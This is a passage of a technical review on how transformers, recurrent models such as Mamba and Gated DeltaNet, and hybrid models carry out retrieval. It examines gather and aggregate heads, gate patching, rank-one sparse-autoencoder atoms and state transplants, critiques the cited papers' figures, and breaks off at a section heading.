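The resulting model scored 66.3% on MMLU. Its score fell to 24.4% without the gather head and to 25.6% without the aggregate head, both about the level of random guessing.

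Those figures describe a model with no spare retrieval heads in its last two layers. The full model is much more robust. On dictionaries with 20 entries, it was right 85.6% of the time, compared with 76% without the gather head and 62% without the aggregate head. Disabling ten retrieval heads lowered its MMLU score from 68.1% to 61.9%, and disabling twenty lowered it to 38.1%. With twenty disabled, its average on knowledge benchmarks fell only from 68.5% to 64.8%. Retrieval in Llama is therefore concentrated in perhaps a few dozen of its 1,024 heads.

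The pruned model averages only 39% on the knowledge benchmarks, where guessing would give about a third, and Bick and colleagues also conclude from this that a model needs little knowledge to do well on MMLU. That doesn't follow, because no head can select the right letter two times out of three unless something in the model distinguishes the right answer from the others. The knowledge benchmarks score the probability of whole answers, and the 14 removed layers may have turned knowledge into fluent text. The pruned model could therefore have most of the knowledge but be unable to express it in words.

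How much these heads matter, and so how concentrated retrieval appears, also depends partly on the format of the prompt. With twenty heads disabled, Llama's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 54.9% to 47.3% when Bick and colleagues scored the answer texts. When the model had to answer the same questions in a conversation, it fell from 84.3% to 49.3%. In the dictionary task, removing single heads had clear effects at 20 to 30 entries, but when the prompt ended with a space, similar effects required much longer dictionaries.

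### The same analysis in Falcon-Mamba and Llamba

Bick and colleagues repeated the pruning on two recurrent models. In *Falcon Mamba*, Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues (2024) trained an attention-free 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on 5.8 trillion tokens. In *Llamba*, Bick, Katsch and colleagues (2025) made Llamba-8B from the transformer Llama-3.1-8B by replacing attention with a variant of Mamba-2 and training the result to imitate the original.

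| Heads kept in the two critical layers | Llama-3.1-8B | Llamba-8B | Falcon-Mamba-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and aggregate | 66.3% | 58.9% | 52.3% |
| Aggregate only | 24.4% | 42.2% | 35.9% |
| Gather only | 25.6% | 38.0% | 39.4% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 29.8% | 25.0% |

(The entries are MMLU scores. The top row keeps one gather head and one aggregate head in Llama, one and two in Llamba, and four channels of each kind in Falcon-Mamba, out of 8,192 per layer.)

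A few heads clearly do much of the retrieval in the recurrent models too. But removing either the gather heads or the aggregate heads brings accuracy close to guessing only in Llama, though the paper states this more generally. In Llamba and Falcon-Mamba, keeping only one kind preserves about 40% to 50% of the advantage over guessing. The two roles seem less separate in these models than in Llama. Heads in earlier layers, which this experiment leaves in place, may already do some gathering. The gather heads may also carry some information to the end of the prompt, since the model does better than chance without any aggregate head in the next layer.

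Bick and colleagues tested these roles more directly by masking the remaining heads' attention or implicit attention matrices, which restricted where the heads could read from. Gather heads could mix tokens only within a segment, and aggregate heads could read only from the last token of each segment. Bick and colleagues report that all three models still matched their unmodified MMLU scores, though elsewhere they put the pruned Falcon-Mamba at 86% of its original score. If accuracy survives the mask, the heads don't need any other links, but this doesn't show what the summaries contain. Testing that would require replacing the vector at one line break with a summary of another option and checking whether the answer changes.

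Llamba is weak evidence that recurrent models arrive at this mechanism on their own. Its developers copied Llama's MLPs, embeddings and output matrix, then trained the new layers in three stages. The first used 500 million tokens to make each layer's mixing matrix resemble the attention matrix of the corresponding Llama layer. The second matched the layers' outputs to Llama's, and the third matched the final predictions. Llamba's critical heads are in layers 16 and 17, the same layers as Llama's, most likely because Llamba inherited the mechanism, although the head numbers within each layer differ.

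Falcon-Mamba was not trained to imitate attention matrices. Its critical layers are 35 and 36 out of 64, just past the middle, as in Llama. The evidence for independent convergence therefore comes from one model, which has a rather incomplete version of the two-step mechanism.

### Are recurrent heads weaker or only different?

Bick and colleagues argue that the mechanism works less well in recurrent models because each head is weaker. In their maps of the mixing patterns, Llama's aggregate head focuses sharply on the line breaks, while the aggregate heads in Llamba and Falcon-Mamba also put weight on neighbouring tokens. The recurrent models' gather heads also include tokens from outside the segment.

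They attribute this smoothness to the continuous nature of the recurrent state. The lack of a softmax probably contributes too. Suppose a query matches one token with a score of 5 and its neighbour with a score of 2. Softmax gives the first token about 20 times as much weight as the second, while a linear readout gives it only 2.5 times as much. For Falcon-Mamba, some of the smoothness could come from off-by-one writing, if the maps leave out the short convolution.

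The number of heads a model needs is a poor measure of how strong those heads are. Llama reaches 98% of its original MMLU score with one aggregate head, Llamba 95% with two, and Falcon-Mamba 86% with four. But a Llama head outputs 128 numbers and a Falcon-Mamba channel outputs only one, so it is, if anything, impressive that four channels are enough to choose among four letters most of the time.

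They also argue that many weak heads contribute to retrieval in Llamba, because its accuracy falls more gradually as heads are disabled. With thirty heads disabled, Llamba-8B's MMLU score fell only from 60.7% to 58.1%. However, they chose these heads by their effect on the dictionary task, and the thirty included none of the three heads that pruning had found critical for MMLU. The loss may be small because the disabled heads matter little for MMLU. The small loss also suggests that Llamba uses largely different heads for multiple choice and for dictionaries, which would weaken the claim of a general retrieval mechanism.

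The list for Llama-3.1-8B also has a problem. It omits both critical heads, even though removing the aggregate head had lowered dictionary accuracy to 62%, which would rank that head near the top. None of the list's 50 entries has a head number above 23, although the model's head numbers go up to 31. The column probably belongs to another model.

Replacing a recurrent head with attention gives better evidence. Bick and colleagues built a different version of Llamba-8B solely by training each layer separately to imitate its Llama counterpart. It scored 64% on the knowledge benchmarks, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, against Llama's 67%. They then put back one original Llama layer at a time. Most replacements had little effect or lowered the MMLU score, but restoring layer 17 raised it to 50%. Restoring only head 24 in that layer raised it to 44%, and adding head 27 brought it to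 50%.

So two attention heads closed half the gap. They fitted unusually well because the surrounding layers had learned to imitate the model the heads came from. The ordinary Llamba-8B, which its developers trained as a whole, gets 60.7% without any attention, so recurrent layers can learn this task much better than the experiment might suggest.

A follow-up supports the claim that few heads matter for retrieval. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, converted Llama-3.2-1B into a recurrent model that scored 13% on the dictionary task. Keeping the ten most important of Llama's 512 attention heads raised the score to 99%. In hybrid models trained from scratch, aggregation likewise tends to happen in the attention layers.

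### The disagreement with Arora and colleagues

These results seem to contradict the original conclusion of Arora and colleagues that Mamba, unlike transformers, solves recall without induction. Bick and colleagues, who studied large pretrained models on ordinary benchmarks, attribute the contradiction to Arora and colleagues having trained models of up to three layers on artificial tasks. They argue that shallow models trained on toy tasks may learn mechanisms that don't generalise.

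Arora and colleagues have revised that conclusion, and the remaining dispute is whether association and retrieval happen in one layer or two.

Depth and pretraining don't explain that very well, since Mamba-130m is pretrained and has 24 layers, yet still seems to do both in layer 17. The distance between the items to be linked explains it better. A short convolution can combine an adjacent key and value, but an MMLU option may be ten tokens long, which is more than a single convolution covers. The recurrence therefore has to collect the segment first, and a later layer can then store the result.

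Results on the tree-structured task of Arora and colleagues, where the distances vary, partly support this. Mamba models without convolutions used two layers for the task, but those with convolutions still used only one, so distance can't be the whole explanation.

Testing Falcon-Mamba on both adjacent pairs such as "C 3" and long dictionary entries could help distinguish the two explanations. If distance determines how many layers are needed, the model should need only one layer for the adjacent pairs and two for the long entries. If pretraining or depth determines it, the model should use two layers for both. No one seems to have published this comparison.

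### A phone book with the query first

A transformer and a recurrent model may follow the same steps but differ in how reliably they carry them out. The usual explanation for Mamba's failures is that its state fills up. Yarden and colleagues test this by naming the person before the phone book. The model then needs to keep only one ten-digit number, which takes about 33 bits. In the Mamba-2 model that Waleffe and colleagues trained, one layer's state has 1,048,576 numbers.

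Waleffe and colleagues had already found that this order helped Mamba, but its accuracy still fell well before the list reached the length of the training texts. A selective model should be able to ignore the irrelevant entries and store the right one, so Yarden and colleagues looked for where this fails. They used the same 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model and Codestral-Mamba, a 7.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model for code.

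Each prompt names the person twice, asks the model to memorise that person's number, gives a list of random names and numbers, and then asks for the number. The flagged version puts the word "target" before the right entry, which looks like all the others in the unflagged version. The flag adds at most two tokens and no information that the model couldn't work out from the name, yet it more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long lists.

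The flag could have made the number easier to find in the state at the end, or it could have improved what the model stored. To distinguish these, Yarden and colleagues replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions and trained linear probes to identify the right person's profession from each layer's state. The probes did better on flagged prompts, and from earlier layers on. This suggests that the flag improved storage, but the evidence is only correlational.

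### Changing the gates at ten digits

Yarden and colleagues found that when the flag is present, the selection gates favour the right number's digits over other digits more clearly and in earlier layers. To test whether this difference affects accuracy, they ran the unflagged prompt but replaced the gate values at the right number's ten digits with those from the flagged run. Accuracy rose almost to the flagged level. Putting unflagged gate values into the flagged prompt lowered accuracy to the unflagged level.

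Replacing the gates at ten tokens changes 71,680 values in the larger model, because it covers all 128 heads in all 56 layers. The tokens themselves and the gates at every other entry stay as they were in the unflagged prompt. Because the effect appears in both directions and the replacement values come from the model itself, this is strong evidence that the gates account for most of the flag's benefit.

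In another experiment, the researchers left out the flagged run and multiplied the gates at the ten digits by a constant. Increasing the gates brought accuracy close to 100%, and reducing them brought it close to zero. This isn't a usable fix, because the researchers had to specify which digits mattered, but it shows that the rest of the model can store and read out the number if the write is strong enough.

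Since enlarging the gates works, the number is probably stored mainly in slowly decaying heads. A larger gate makes each digit erase more of the digits before it. Suppose a head has A = −1 and a gate of 0.1 at each digit. After the tenth digit, the first survives with a strength of 0.1 × exp(−0.9), or 0.041. Tripling all ten gates lowers this to 0.3 × exp(−2.7), or 0.020. In a head with A = −0.01, tripling the gates instead raises the first digit's strength from 0.099 to 0.292. Endy and colleagues found that Mamba also carries the subject in slowly decaying heads during factual recall.

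### Relevance reaches the gates late

Even if stronger gates are enough, the model doesn't open them by itself. The gate at a digit depends only on that layer's input for the digit, so it can respond to relevance only if that input shows that the entry belongs to the person in the question. Without the flag, the model has to work this out by comparing the entry's name with the one it read hundreds of tokens earlier, then pass the result to the digits. In effect, it has to complete one retrieval before it can decide what to store for the next.

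Yarden and colleagues measured how many layers this takes by training probes on the last digit of each entry to tell the right entry from the others. With the flag, the residual stream contained a clear signal after one or two layers, while without it the signal kept growing for nearly ten. The gates were slower still, with probes on their values improving gradually over roughly ten layers, starting at about the depth where relevance first appeared in the residual stream.

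They then repeated the gate patch on the first layer only, the first two layers, and so on. The gains came mostly from the early to middle layers, including some where the unflagged gates didn't yet reflect relevance. Replacing the tokens' whole representations instead of only their gates gave a very similar curve. So in this range, the main problem seems to be the gates rather than the content or the directions under which the layer stores it.

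Yarden and colleagues summarise this as a signal that arrives too late, but their own results suggest a slightly different problem in some of the critical layers. There, probes could already read relevance perfectly from the residual stream, but the gates failed to reflect it because their learned weights gave it too little influence. Different training might be enough to fix that, whereas a late signal may call for a different architecture, for instance one whose gates can take the state into account. Yarden and colleagues leave open which problem is more important, and mention that ordinary training may favour local patterns over distant context.

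### Can the gates explain the weak heads?

A transformer can wait to select relevant items until an aggregate head acts at the end of the prompt. An aggregate head in Mamba can select only from what its layer has already stored, at strengths the gates set earlier. Even if it follows the same procedure as its counterpart in Llama, it could return a blurred or wrong answer because the right item was stored too weakly.

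Like the query-first phone book, MMLU puts the question first. By the time Mamba reaches the line break after the option "Access Point", it has the information it needs to write that option into its state more strongly. If information about relevance reaches the aggregate layer's gates too late, all four options will enter the state at similar strengths, and the readout alone will have to separate them.

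This explanation plausibly connects the two sets of findings, but nobody has shown that it holds in a single model. Yarden and colleagues didn't look for gather and aggregate heads, and Bick and colleagues didn't study the gates. The explanation in this form also can't apply to Llamba. In Mamba-2, a shared gate, Δ, ties forgetting to writing. Llamba's developers removed Δ, so its layers set forgetting without that gate, yet its aggregation still seems weaker than Llama's.

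Falcon-Mamba would be the best model for a direct test, since it has both the selection gate and known aggregate channels. The test would raise the gates of only those four channels at the line break after the right option, and at the next token in case the channels write one position late. If this raised MMLU accuracy much more than doing the same for a wrong option, weak writing would be a good explanation for the weak heads. If the right option was already strong in the state and accuracy hardly changed, the readout would be the more likely cause.

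## Reading and replacing single writes to the recurrent state

Raising the gates at ten digits changes how strongly a layer stores them, but doesn't show what the layer stores. One way to find out would be to break a state write into parts with recognisable meanings, as sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do for the residual stream. An SAE rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features, each multiplied by a coefficient. If a feature captures something the model uses, replacing the original with it should leave the output much the same.

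### Why an ordinary feature doesn't fit

In Gated DeltaNet, each token writes a matrix, β v kᵀ, into the state. If the key and value have 128 numbers each, the matrix has 16,384 entries, but the two vectors determine all of them. The matrix has rank one, so every query gets back a multiple of v and affects only the size of that multiple. A residual-stream feature can't replace a single write because it is a vector, and adding it to the layer's input would change the keys, values and gates all at once.

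An SAE can also be trained on the state itself, flattened into a vector of 16,384 entries. Each feature can then be reshaped into a matrix, but that matrix usually mixes many key–value pairs, up to 128. Replacing a single write with this matrix would add several associations at once.

Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, solves this by restricting each feature, or atom, to a rank-one matrix v_i w_iᵀ. Here v_i plays the part of a value and w_i that of a key. (The paper writes the model's own matrix the other way round, as k vᵀ. The order here follows the earlier equations.) Training minimises

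‖S_t − M − Σ a_i v_i w_iᵀ‖² + λ L_dead

where M is the average state and a_i is an atom's coefficient. The sum includes only the 32 atoms with the largest coefficients, and the last term revives atoms that have stopped being active. Each head gets its own SAE with 2,048 atoms, trained on states from 5,000 web texts.

The target is the whole state, which holds writes from many tokens. The objective does not require an atom to resemble the write from any one token.

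The main model is Qwen3.5-0.8B, a hybrid with 18 Gated DeltaNet layers and six attention layers (*dQwen3.5*, 2026). In head 4 of layer 9, only 316 atoms were ever active on held-out text. Some have recognisable triggers. One is active at delimiters next to numerals in lists, and another on fragments of newly introduced proper nouns. Young sorted the atoms into two groups by their cosine similarity to the model's writes at the positions where they were active. The similarity was clear but modest for 222 atoms, at about 0.26, and close to zero for the other 94.

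### Replacing one write with one atom

At each position, the replacement test takes the most active atom, removes the model's write and inserts the atom:

S_t ← S_t − β_t v_t k_tᵀ + a_i v_i w_iᵀ

The model then continues its run. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its final output and the intact model's, so lower is better. For comparison, one run deletes the write without replacing it, and another inserts a random atom with the same coefficient.

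Young found that replacing a write with the learned atom did better than deleting it at 92.4% of 4,851 positions in head 4 of layers 1, 9 and 17. In layer 9, the median divergence was 0.40 nats with the atom, 1.09 with deletion and 2.02 with a random atom. Results were similar across that layer, where the 15 heads with any active atoms averaged 89.3%. In one head of Mamba-2-370M, the atom did better than deletion at 88.1% of 2,500 positions.

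An atom can do less damage than deletion without matching the write closely. If damage is proportional to the squared distance between the inserted matrix and the true write, an atom with a cosine of 0.26 beats deletion whenever it is less than 52% as long as the write, though even at the best length it removes only 7% of the damage. The actual atoms cut the median divergence by well over half, so they must match the write better in the directions that affect the output than the cosine suggests.

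But the atoms with cosines near zero beat deletion almost as often as the better-aligned ones (89.0% of the time against 91.4%), and overlap with the write can't explain that. When Young enlarged one of the atoms with near-zero cosines to the size of the model's write, the divergence rose to 13 times that of deletion. Better-aligned atoms enlarged in the same way still beat deletion. Beating deletion at its natural, small size is therefore weak evidence that an atom contains what the model wrote.

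Deletion also does more harm than skipping the update would, because the delta rule adds only a correction to what the state already returns. In the notation of *PACE* (2026), a method for storing recurrent states in four bits per number, Gated DeltaNet's correction is the rank-one matrix u_t k_tᵀ, with

u_t = β_t (v_t − α_t S_(t−1) k_t)

If the state already returns exactly v_t for that key and nothing decays, u_t is zero. But the replacement test deletes β_t v_t k_tᵀ and leaves the erasure in place, so with β_t = 0.5 the state would then return only half of v_t. Deleting and replacing u_t k_tᵀ instead would be a cleaner test. This objection doesn't apply to Mamba-2's 88.1%, because Mamba-2 doesn't erase by key.

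The effect sizes are hard to interpret. Deleting one write in one of the model's 288 recurrent heads reportedly shifts the output by a median of 1.09 nats. Yet deleting the writes of all 222 better-aligned atoms wherever they were active raised the loss by just 0.005 bits per token over 20 passages, and the paper gives median divergences of 0.0004 to 0.0007 for individual atoms in this group. It doesn't reconcile these figures, so the win rates are safer to rely on than the effect sizes.

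The restriction to rank one may not be needed in practice either. Young trained an ordinary SAE on the flattened state and kept only the largest rank-one part of its reconstruction. Inserting that part beat deletion at 91.4% of positions in layer 9 of Qwen3.5-0.8B, compared with 91.3% for the purpose-built atoms. In an earlier, smaller test on Mamba-2, the purpose-built atoms did better, at 82.9% compared with 76.3%.

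### How one write changes a logit

The state update is linear in the old state, so we can calculate by hand how a small edit affects later states. Suppose we add ε v_i w_iᵀ to the state at token t₀ and want to know how this changes the logit of some word T at a later token t.

1. The edit doesn't change the layer's input, so later keys, values and gates stay the same. Subtracting the original run from the edited one cancels all later writes and leaves only the difference: δS_s = α_s δS_(s−1) (I − β_s k_s k_sᵀ).
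2. If w_i is nearly perpendicular to the later keys, the bracket hardly changes anything, and the edit only fades. At token t it is ε G v_i w_iᵀ, where G is the product of the forget gates α from t₀ + 1 to t.
3. Reading with the query q_t returns ε G (w_i · q_t) v_i.
4. Let e_T be the output-embedding vector of T, carried back through the head's output matrix. Leaving out whatever later layers do, the logit changes by

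Δlogit_T ≈ ε · G · (w_i · q_t) · (v_i · e_T)

So an edit matters if it survives until the reading token, that token's query matches the edit's key, and its value points towards the word.

For example, suppose an edit of size 1.5 is read two tokens later, with forget gates of 0.9 and 0.8, so G = 0.72. If w_i · q_t = 0.5 and v_i · e_T = 2, the logit rises by 1.5 × 0.72 × 0.5 × 2 = 1.08, which almost triples the word's odds against any word whose logit stays the same. If one of the two tokens has β = 1 and a key that overlaps with the edit's key by 0.6 and with the query by 0.5, the delta rule erases part of the edit. The match with the query then falls from 0.5 to 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the logit rises by only 0.43. The formula leaves out this erasure and would still give 1.08.

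Young reports that the formula fits measured logit changes with a median R² of 0.98 across 50 atoms, four edit sizes and 500 prompts. (An R² of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than predicting the average.) The fit holds for the few most affected tokens, but R² drops to about 0.05 by the fiftieth.

The main text says the formula has no fitted parameters, but in the appendix G is fitted by least squares for every combination of prompt, atom and word. The fitted G therefore includes the effect of the later layers as well as the product of the gates. Because it is fitted separately for each combination, G can compensate for errors in the other factors, so the 0.98 is weak evidence of how well the formula would predict a new case.

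Another of Young's experiments comes closer to such a test. It uses the formula to choose a direction that should raise a given word's logit, writes it at one position and measures the change. The change had the predicted sign in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the correlation between predicted and actual sizes was only 0.16. The pooled R² was −0.06, close to the values for Mamba-2 (−0.07) and Qwen3.5-4B (−0.05), which the paper lists as failures of the formula. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the formula seems good for choosing the direction of an edit but not for predicting how much the edit will change the logit.

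### Steering through the state

Writing a useful direction into the state is enough to steer generation. In the generation experiment, Young wrote the direction for a chosen word at three consecutive positions, each time with three times the length of the model's own write, and let the model generate 20 tokens. Among words the unmodified model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th, the share that appeared in the continuation rose from 33.3% to 100%.

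That figure covers 300 of the 1,200 trials at this strength. The other 900 used words that didn't suit the context, mostly with initial ranks beyond 10,000. The edit moved these words up by thousands of places, but none of them appeared, so the rate over all trials rose from 8.3% to 25.0%. Strengthening the edit to six times the length of the model's write lowered the overall rate to 16.7%.

The 100% rate also looks less reliable given the other results. For the mid-ranked words, the rate was 33.3% without the edit, 66.7% with a weaker edit and 100% with the best one. Exact thirds of 300 trials would be an odd coincidence if the trials were independent, so many are probably near-repeats of a few cases. The paper reports a comparison with the unmodified model, but not with an equally long write in a random direction.

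A test on Qwen3.5-4B did include such a control. Amplifying atoms that are more active at sentence boundaries reduced the line breaks in 400 generated tokens from 16.8 to 11.2, while amplifying random atoms raised them to 19.0. The same procedure with proper-noun atoms in another layer did not change the rate of capitalised words.

As far as Young knows, the generation edit is the first to steer the memory in such layers. Paulo and colleagues had already steered Mamba and RWKV-5 in 2024 by editing the whole state. Young's edit is new in that it has the shape of a single write and a formula picks its direction.

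### Where replacement fails

The same test gives very different results in other models.

| Model | Cosine of aligned atoms with the model's writes | Positions | Atom beats deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.26 | 4,851 | 92.4% |
| Mamba-2-370M | 0.06 | 2,500 | 88.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.15 | 600 | 48% |
| DeltaNet-1.3B | 0.997 | 395 | 48.3% |
| RWKV-7-1.5B | 0.18 | 6,591 | 45.3% |

(The cosines are medians over the better-aligned group of atoms, which in DeltaNet has only six members. Each of the lower four rows covers a single head.)

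An atom that is no better than deletion should win about half the time, so the last three rows are failures. The 4B result is the most worrying, because this model has the same kind of recurrent layer as the one where the method works. Young rules out poor training because the larger model's SAE reconstructs states with a smaller error (5.6 × 10⁻⁶ against 2.2 × 10⁻⁵). But that error depends on the scale of the state and varied about fortyfold between heads in layer 9 of the smaller model, so the comparison is weak evidence against poor training. The proposed diagnosis is still plausible. Training optimizes atoms to rebuild the state, and an atom can do that well without matching any single write. The suggested remedy, an objective that also rewards a match with the write, has not yet been tried.

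The DeltaNet results support the same conclusion. DeltaNet has no forget gate, so the accumulated history dominates its state. The atoms match the average direction of the writes almost perfectly, but they can't replace a single write.

In Mamba-2, replacing writes works, but the methods built on the formula don't. The R² is negative, and the generation edit produced no increase in 3,600 trials. Young attributes the differences between architectures mainly to the shape of what they write, and describes Mamba-2's write as diagonal. But the table of update rules by Peng and colleagues shows that Mamba-2 shrinks its state by one number per head and then adds v_t k_tᵀ, a rank-one matrix like Gated DeltaNet's. Since the two architectures differ in how they erase but not in the rank of what they write, rank doesn't explain why the formula fails in Mamba-2.

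In RWKV-7, Young showed only that some atoms partly align with the model's updates. These atoms have rank two, to cover both the new association and the erasure. They did worse than deletion at more than half of the positions, as did the ordinary SAE, which beat deletion at 47.8%. Young concludes that learned atoms beat deletion in both Mamba-2 and RWKV-7, but the paper's figures contradict this for RWKV-7. Young reports no test of the logit formula or of steering in RWKV-7, so it is still unknown whether single writes in that model can be read or replaced.

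The atoms also change when the SAE is retrained with a different random seed. Fewer than 1% of atoms had a counterpart in another run with a cosine above 0.9, although the sizes of the aligned and unaligned groups varied by only 4% to 12%. An atom for list delimiters may be a useful description of some writes, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a part of the model. A researcher tracing a circuit through such atoms would have to check that the same circuit appears after retraining the SAE.

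### Coarser edits to the state

Other work from 2026 edits the state without trying to isolate one write, and its causal results are often clearer. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that copying the recurrent states of one group of layers from another prompt redirected retrieval in 99% of cases in a hybrid model. *Constant-Memory Recall* (2026) zeroed the matrix state of a small recall model after it had read the pairs. Zeroing the state in the first block reduced accuracy to 3.4% or less in all three training runs, about chance or below, while zeroing it in the second block left accuracy above 99%.

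Linear probes trained on 24,576 examples nonetheless failed to recover the stored values from the first experiment's kind of state at a cosine above 0.9. A state can therefore be necessary for recall even when a reasonable attempt to decode it fails. The paper notes that other linear readouts might succeed.

*Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026) changes how long writes last without changing their content. It alters one number per recurrent head, 288 in Qwen3.5-2B and 768 in each of the 4B and 9B models, to make every head forget faster or more slowly. In the logit formula, this changes only G. With a constant gate of 0.99, 37% of a write remains after 100 tokens, compared with 13% if the head forgets twice as fast.

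Wang and Reid also tested whether a model can reason with content pushed into its state. Their edits act at every prompt token and in many layers. Getting a model to name the new concept was fairly easy. The edits that worked in 258 of 335 trials in Mamba-2 also put the new word among the five most likely next tokens in 290 of 446 trials in Mamba-1 and 662 of 728 in Mamba-3.

The edits worked much less often on questions that required a further step. For example, if the edit replaces Einstein with Newton and the question asks for the first name, the right answer is "Isaac". State edits produced the right answer in 1 of 90 trials in Mamba-1, 2 in Mamba-2 and 16 in Mamba-3, and one trial in each model counted as a success even without an edit. When Wang and Reid also edited the residual stream, the models often output the new concept itself, and Mamba-3's successes fell from 16 to none.

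The generation experiment in *WriteSAE* tests only the easier ability, which is changing the output through the state. It uses the direction that raises a word's logit most directly, so the word's appearance isn't evidence that the model can use the write as a memory. A test of memory would replace the write that stores "Mark" in an IOI sentence with one for "Emma" and check whether the model still rules out the repeated names and answers "Emma".

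## How hybrid models divide retrieval between recurrent and attention layers

The Qwen3.5 models in these experiments are hybrids, so they could do all their retrieval with attention, and their recurrent layers may contribute nothing to it.

### Hybrids in current use

Qwen3.5-9B has eight groups of layers, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. According to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), the developers kept this combination through Qwen3.8. Soule and Bergmann's *IBM Granite 4.0* describes a ratio of nine Mamba-2 layers to one attention layer. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) uses Kimi Delta Attention, which *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes as based on the gated delta rule. Kimi K3 uses the same design and has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to SGLang's *Kimi K3*.

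| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24 Gated DeltaNet | 8 | 3:1 |
| Granite-4.0-H (1B and 7B) | 36 Mamba-2 | 4 | 9:1 |
| Kimi Linear | 20 KDA | 7 | 3:1 |
| Kimi K3 | 69 KDA | 24 | 3:1 |
| Nemotron-H-8B | 24 Mamba-2 | 4 | 6:1 |

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-H* (2025) reports that about 8% of the model's layers are attention layers, but the total includes 24 feed-forward layers. Of the layers that move information between tokens, one in seven is an attention layer.

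### Attention heads do most of the aggregation

Bick and colleagues looked for aggregate heads, which select among summaries of earlier text, in Zamba2-7B, a hybrid with six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer. They picked nine attention heads that were especially important for MMLU and zeroed the last row of each head's attention matrix. This stopped the last token from reading earlier tokens through those heads, but left the heads working at every other position and the Mamba-2 layers intact. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while the average on knowledge benchmarks stayed at about 70%.

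So the Mamba-2 layers couldn't make up for the loss. MMLU accuracy fell much more gradually when Bick and colleagues chose which heads to disable by their importance for the dictionary task. It went from 65.1% to 63.0% with ten heads disabled, 54.0% with thirty and 36.2% with sixty. As in Llamba, the heads that matter for the dictionary task seem to overlap only partly with those that matter for multiple choice.

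Some recurrent heads also matter for retrieval. Bick and colleagues distilled a hybrid from a transformer and disabled its heads one at a time. Disabling a single head brought dictionary accuracy below 70% for 11 of the 20 attention heads and 5 of the 492 recurrent heads.

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, went further and concluded that the recurrent layers in two other hybrids, RecurrentGemma and Jamba, contribute nothing to retrieval. They gave both models the task of finding a sentence hidden in a long irrelevant text. Disabling attention during generation reduced accuracy to zero, and repeating the text and the question didn't help.

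Removing attention shows only that attention is necessary, so that conclusion doesn't follow. One of their own results is also evidence against it. They disabled attention in RecurrentGemma-2B while the model read the prompt, then restored it for generation. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 68.8%, even though only the recurrent layers could have moved information between the prompt's tokens during reading. Finding out what the recurrent layers contribute requires intervening on them directly.

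### Retrieval appears at one attention layer

Zeng, Feng and Chen did this in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, published in November 2026. Each prompt contains a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood" and "cherry=steel", and asks for the value of one key. The researchers also supply the start of the answer, "The value of mango is", so the model only has to predict "wood". All keys and values are single tokens. They used 100 prompts in each of three formats, and the four models they studied most closely were right at least 99% of the time on the main format.

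Researchers looked for where retrieval happens in Qwen3.5-9B by cutting the model off after each layer and feeding the residual stream straight into the final normalisation and output matrix. They measured how often the correct value had the highest logit of the eight candidates, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is the full model's accuracy. The score stayed at 0 until they included layer 19 (numbered from 0), an attention layer they call the reader, when it jumped to 0.67. Performance on six knowledge benchmarks grew gradually with depth. With the first 24 of its 32 layers, the model had 94% of its retrieval score but only 47% of its knowledge score.

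This test is equivalent to a logit lens, so it could miss an answer that an earlier layer had retrieved but stored in directions the output matrix can't decode. The attention pattern gives separate evidence that layer 19 retrieves the answer. From the last token, 83% of the layer's attention weight goes to the correct dictionary entry.

### Why removal and transplant disagree

Next, Zeng and colleagues tested the recurrent layers in blocks. Each block is a run of consecutive recurrent layers, so Qwen3.5-9B has eight blocks of three layers. To remove a block, they set the outputs of its recurrent layers to zero at every position but kept the MLPs and all the attention layers.

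Removing the block just before the reader (layers 16 to 18) cut the reader's attention to the right entry from 83% to 6%, and the right value's average lead over an alternative from 23.8 to 11.6 logits. Accuracy on the main prompt format still stayed at 100%, and later attention layers (23 and 27) still retrieved the answer.

The transplant experiment uses two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions. The donor prompt might ask about "banana" and the host prompt about "ginger". The researchers ran the host prompt but replaced the block's output at the last token with its output from the donor prompt. The model then gave the value of "banana" in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the format. Transplanting the output of any other single block never had this effect.

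These results are compatible because the recurrent blocks after the reader also carry a weaker signal about which key the question names. Suppose, for illustration, that the block before the reader adds 10 points to the entry it selects, and the later blocks together add 3 to the entry named in the host's question.

| Intervention | "ginger" | "banana" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 0 | Value of "ginger" |
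| Block removed | 3 | 0 | Value of "ginger" |
| Block's output transplanted | 3 | 10 | Value of "banana" |

When the block is removed, nothing competes with the weaker signal, whereas a transplant overrides that signal. Accuracy after removal is therefore a poor guide to what the block does when it is present, as with GPT-2's name movers and their backups.

The backup is weaker or absent in smaller models. Removing the corresponding block reduced accuracy to 13% in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to zero in Granite-4.0-1B.

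### The early block preserves the words

Zeng and colleagues call the first block Encode and the block before the reader Address. Removing the Encode block from Qwen3.5-9B cut accuracy to 1%, and removing only that block's first layer cut it to 5%.

To find out what the Encode block supplies, researchers changed an entry in the prompt, such as "apple=red", to "apple=yellow". They then replaced the block's output at "yellow" with its output at "red" from the original prompt. The model answered "red" 98% of the time, even though the text and token embedding were still "yellow". Swapping keys instead of values gave the same success rate. Later layers therefore seem to rely more on the Encode block's output for a word than on the word's original embedding.

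The researchers replaced the block with a single linear map applied to each token separately, and accuracy stayed at 100%, so the block doesn't need its recurrence for this task. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10.6 to 44.7, so the original block also helps the model predict ordinary text.

"Encode" may be too specific a name for a part of the retrieval circuit. Zeroing the block's recurrent outputs raised perplexity to 1,059, so the model had largely stopped working as a language model and would probably have failed at almost any task, not just retrieval.

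### The later block builds the attention query

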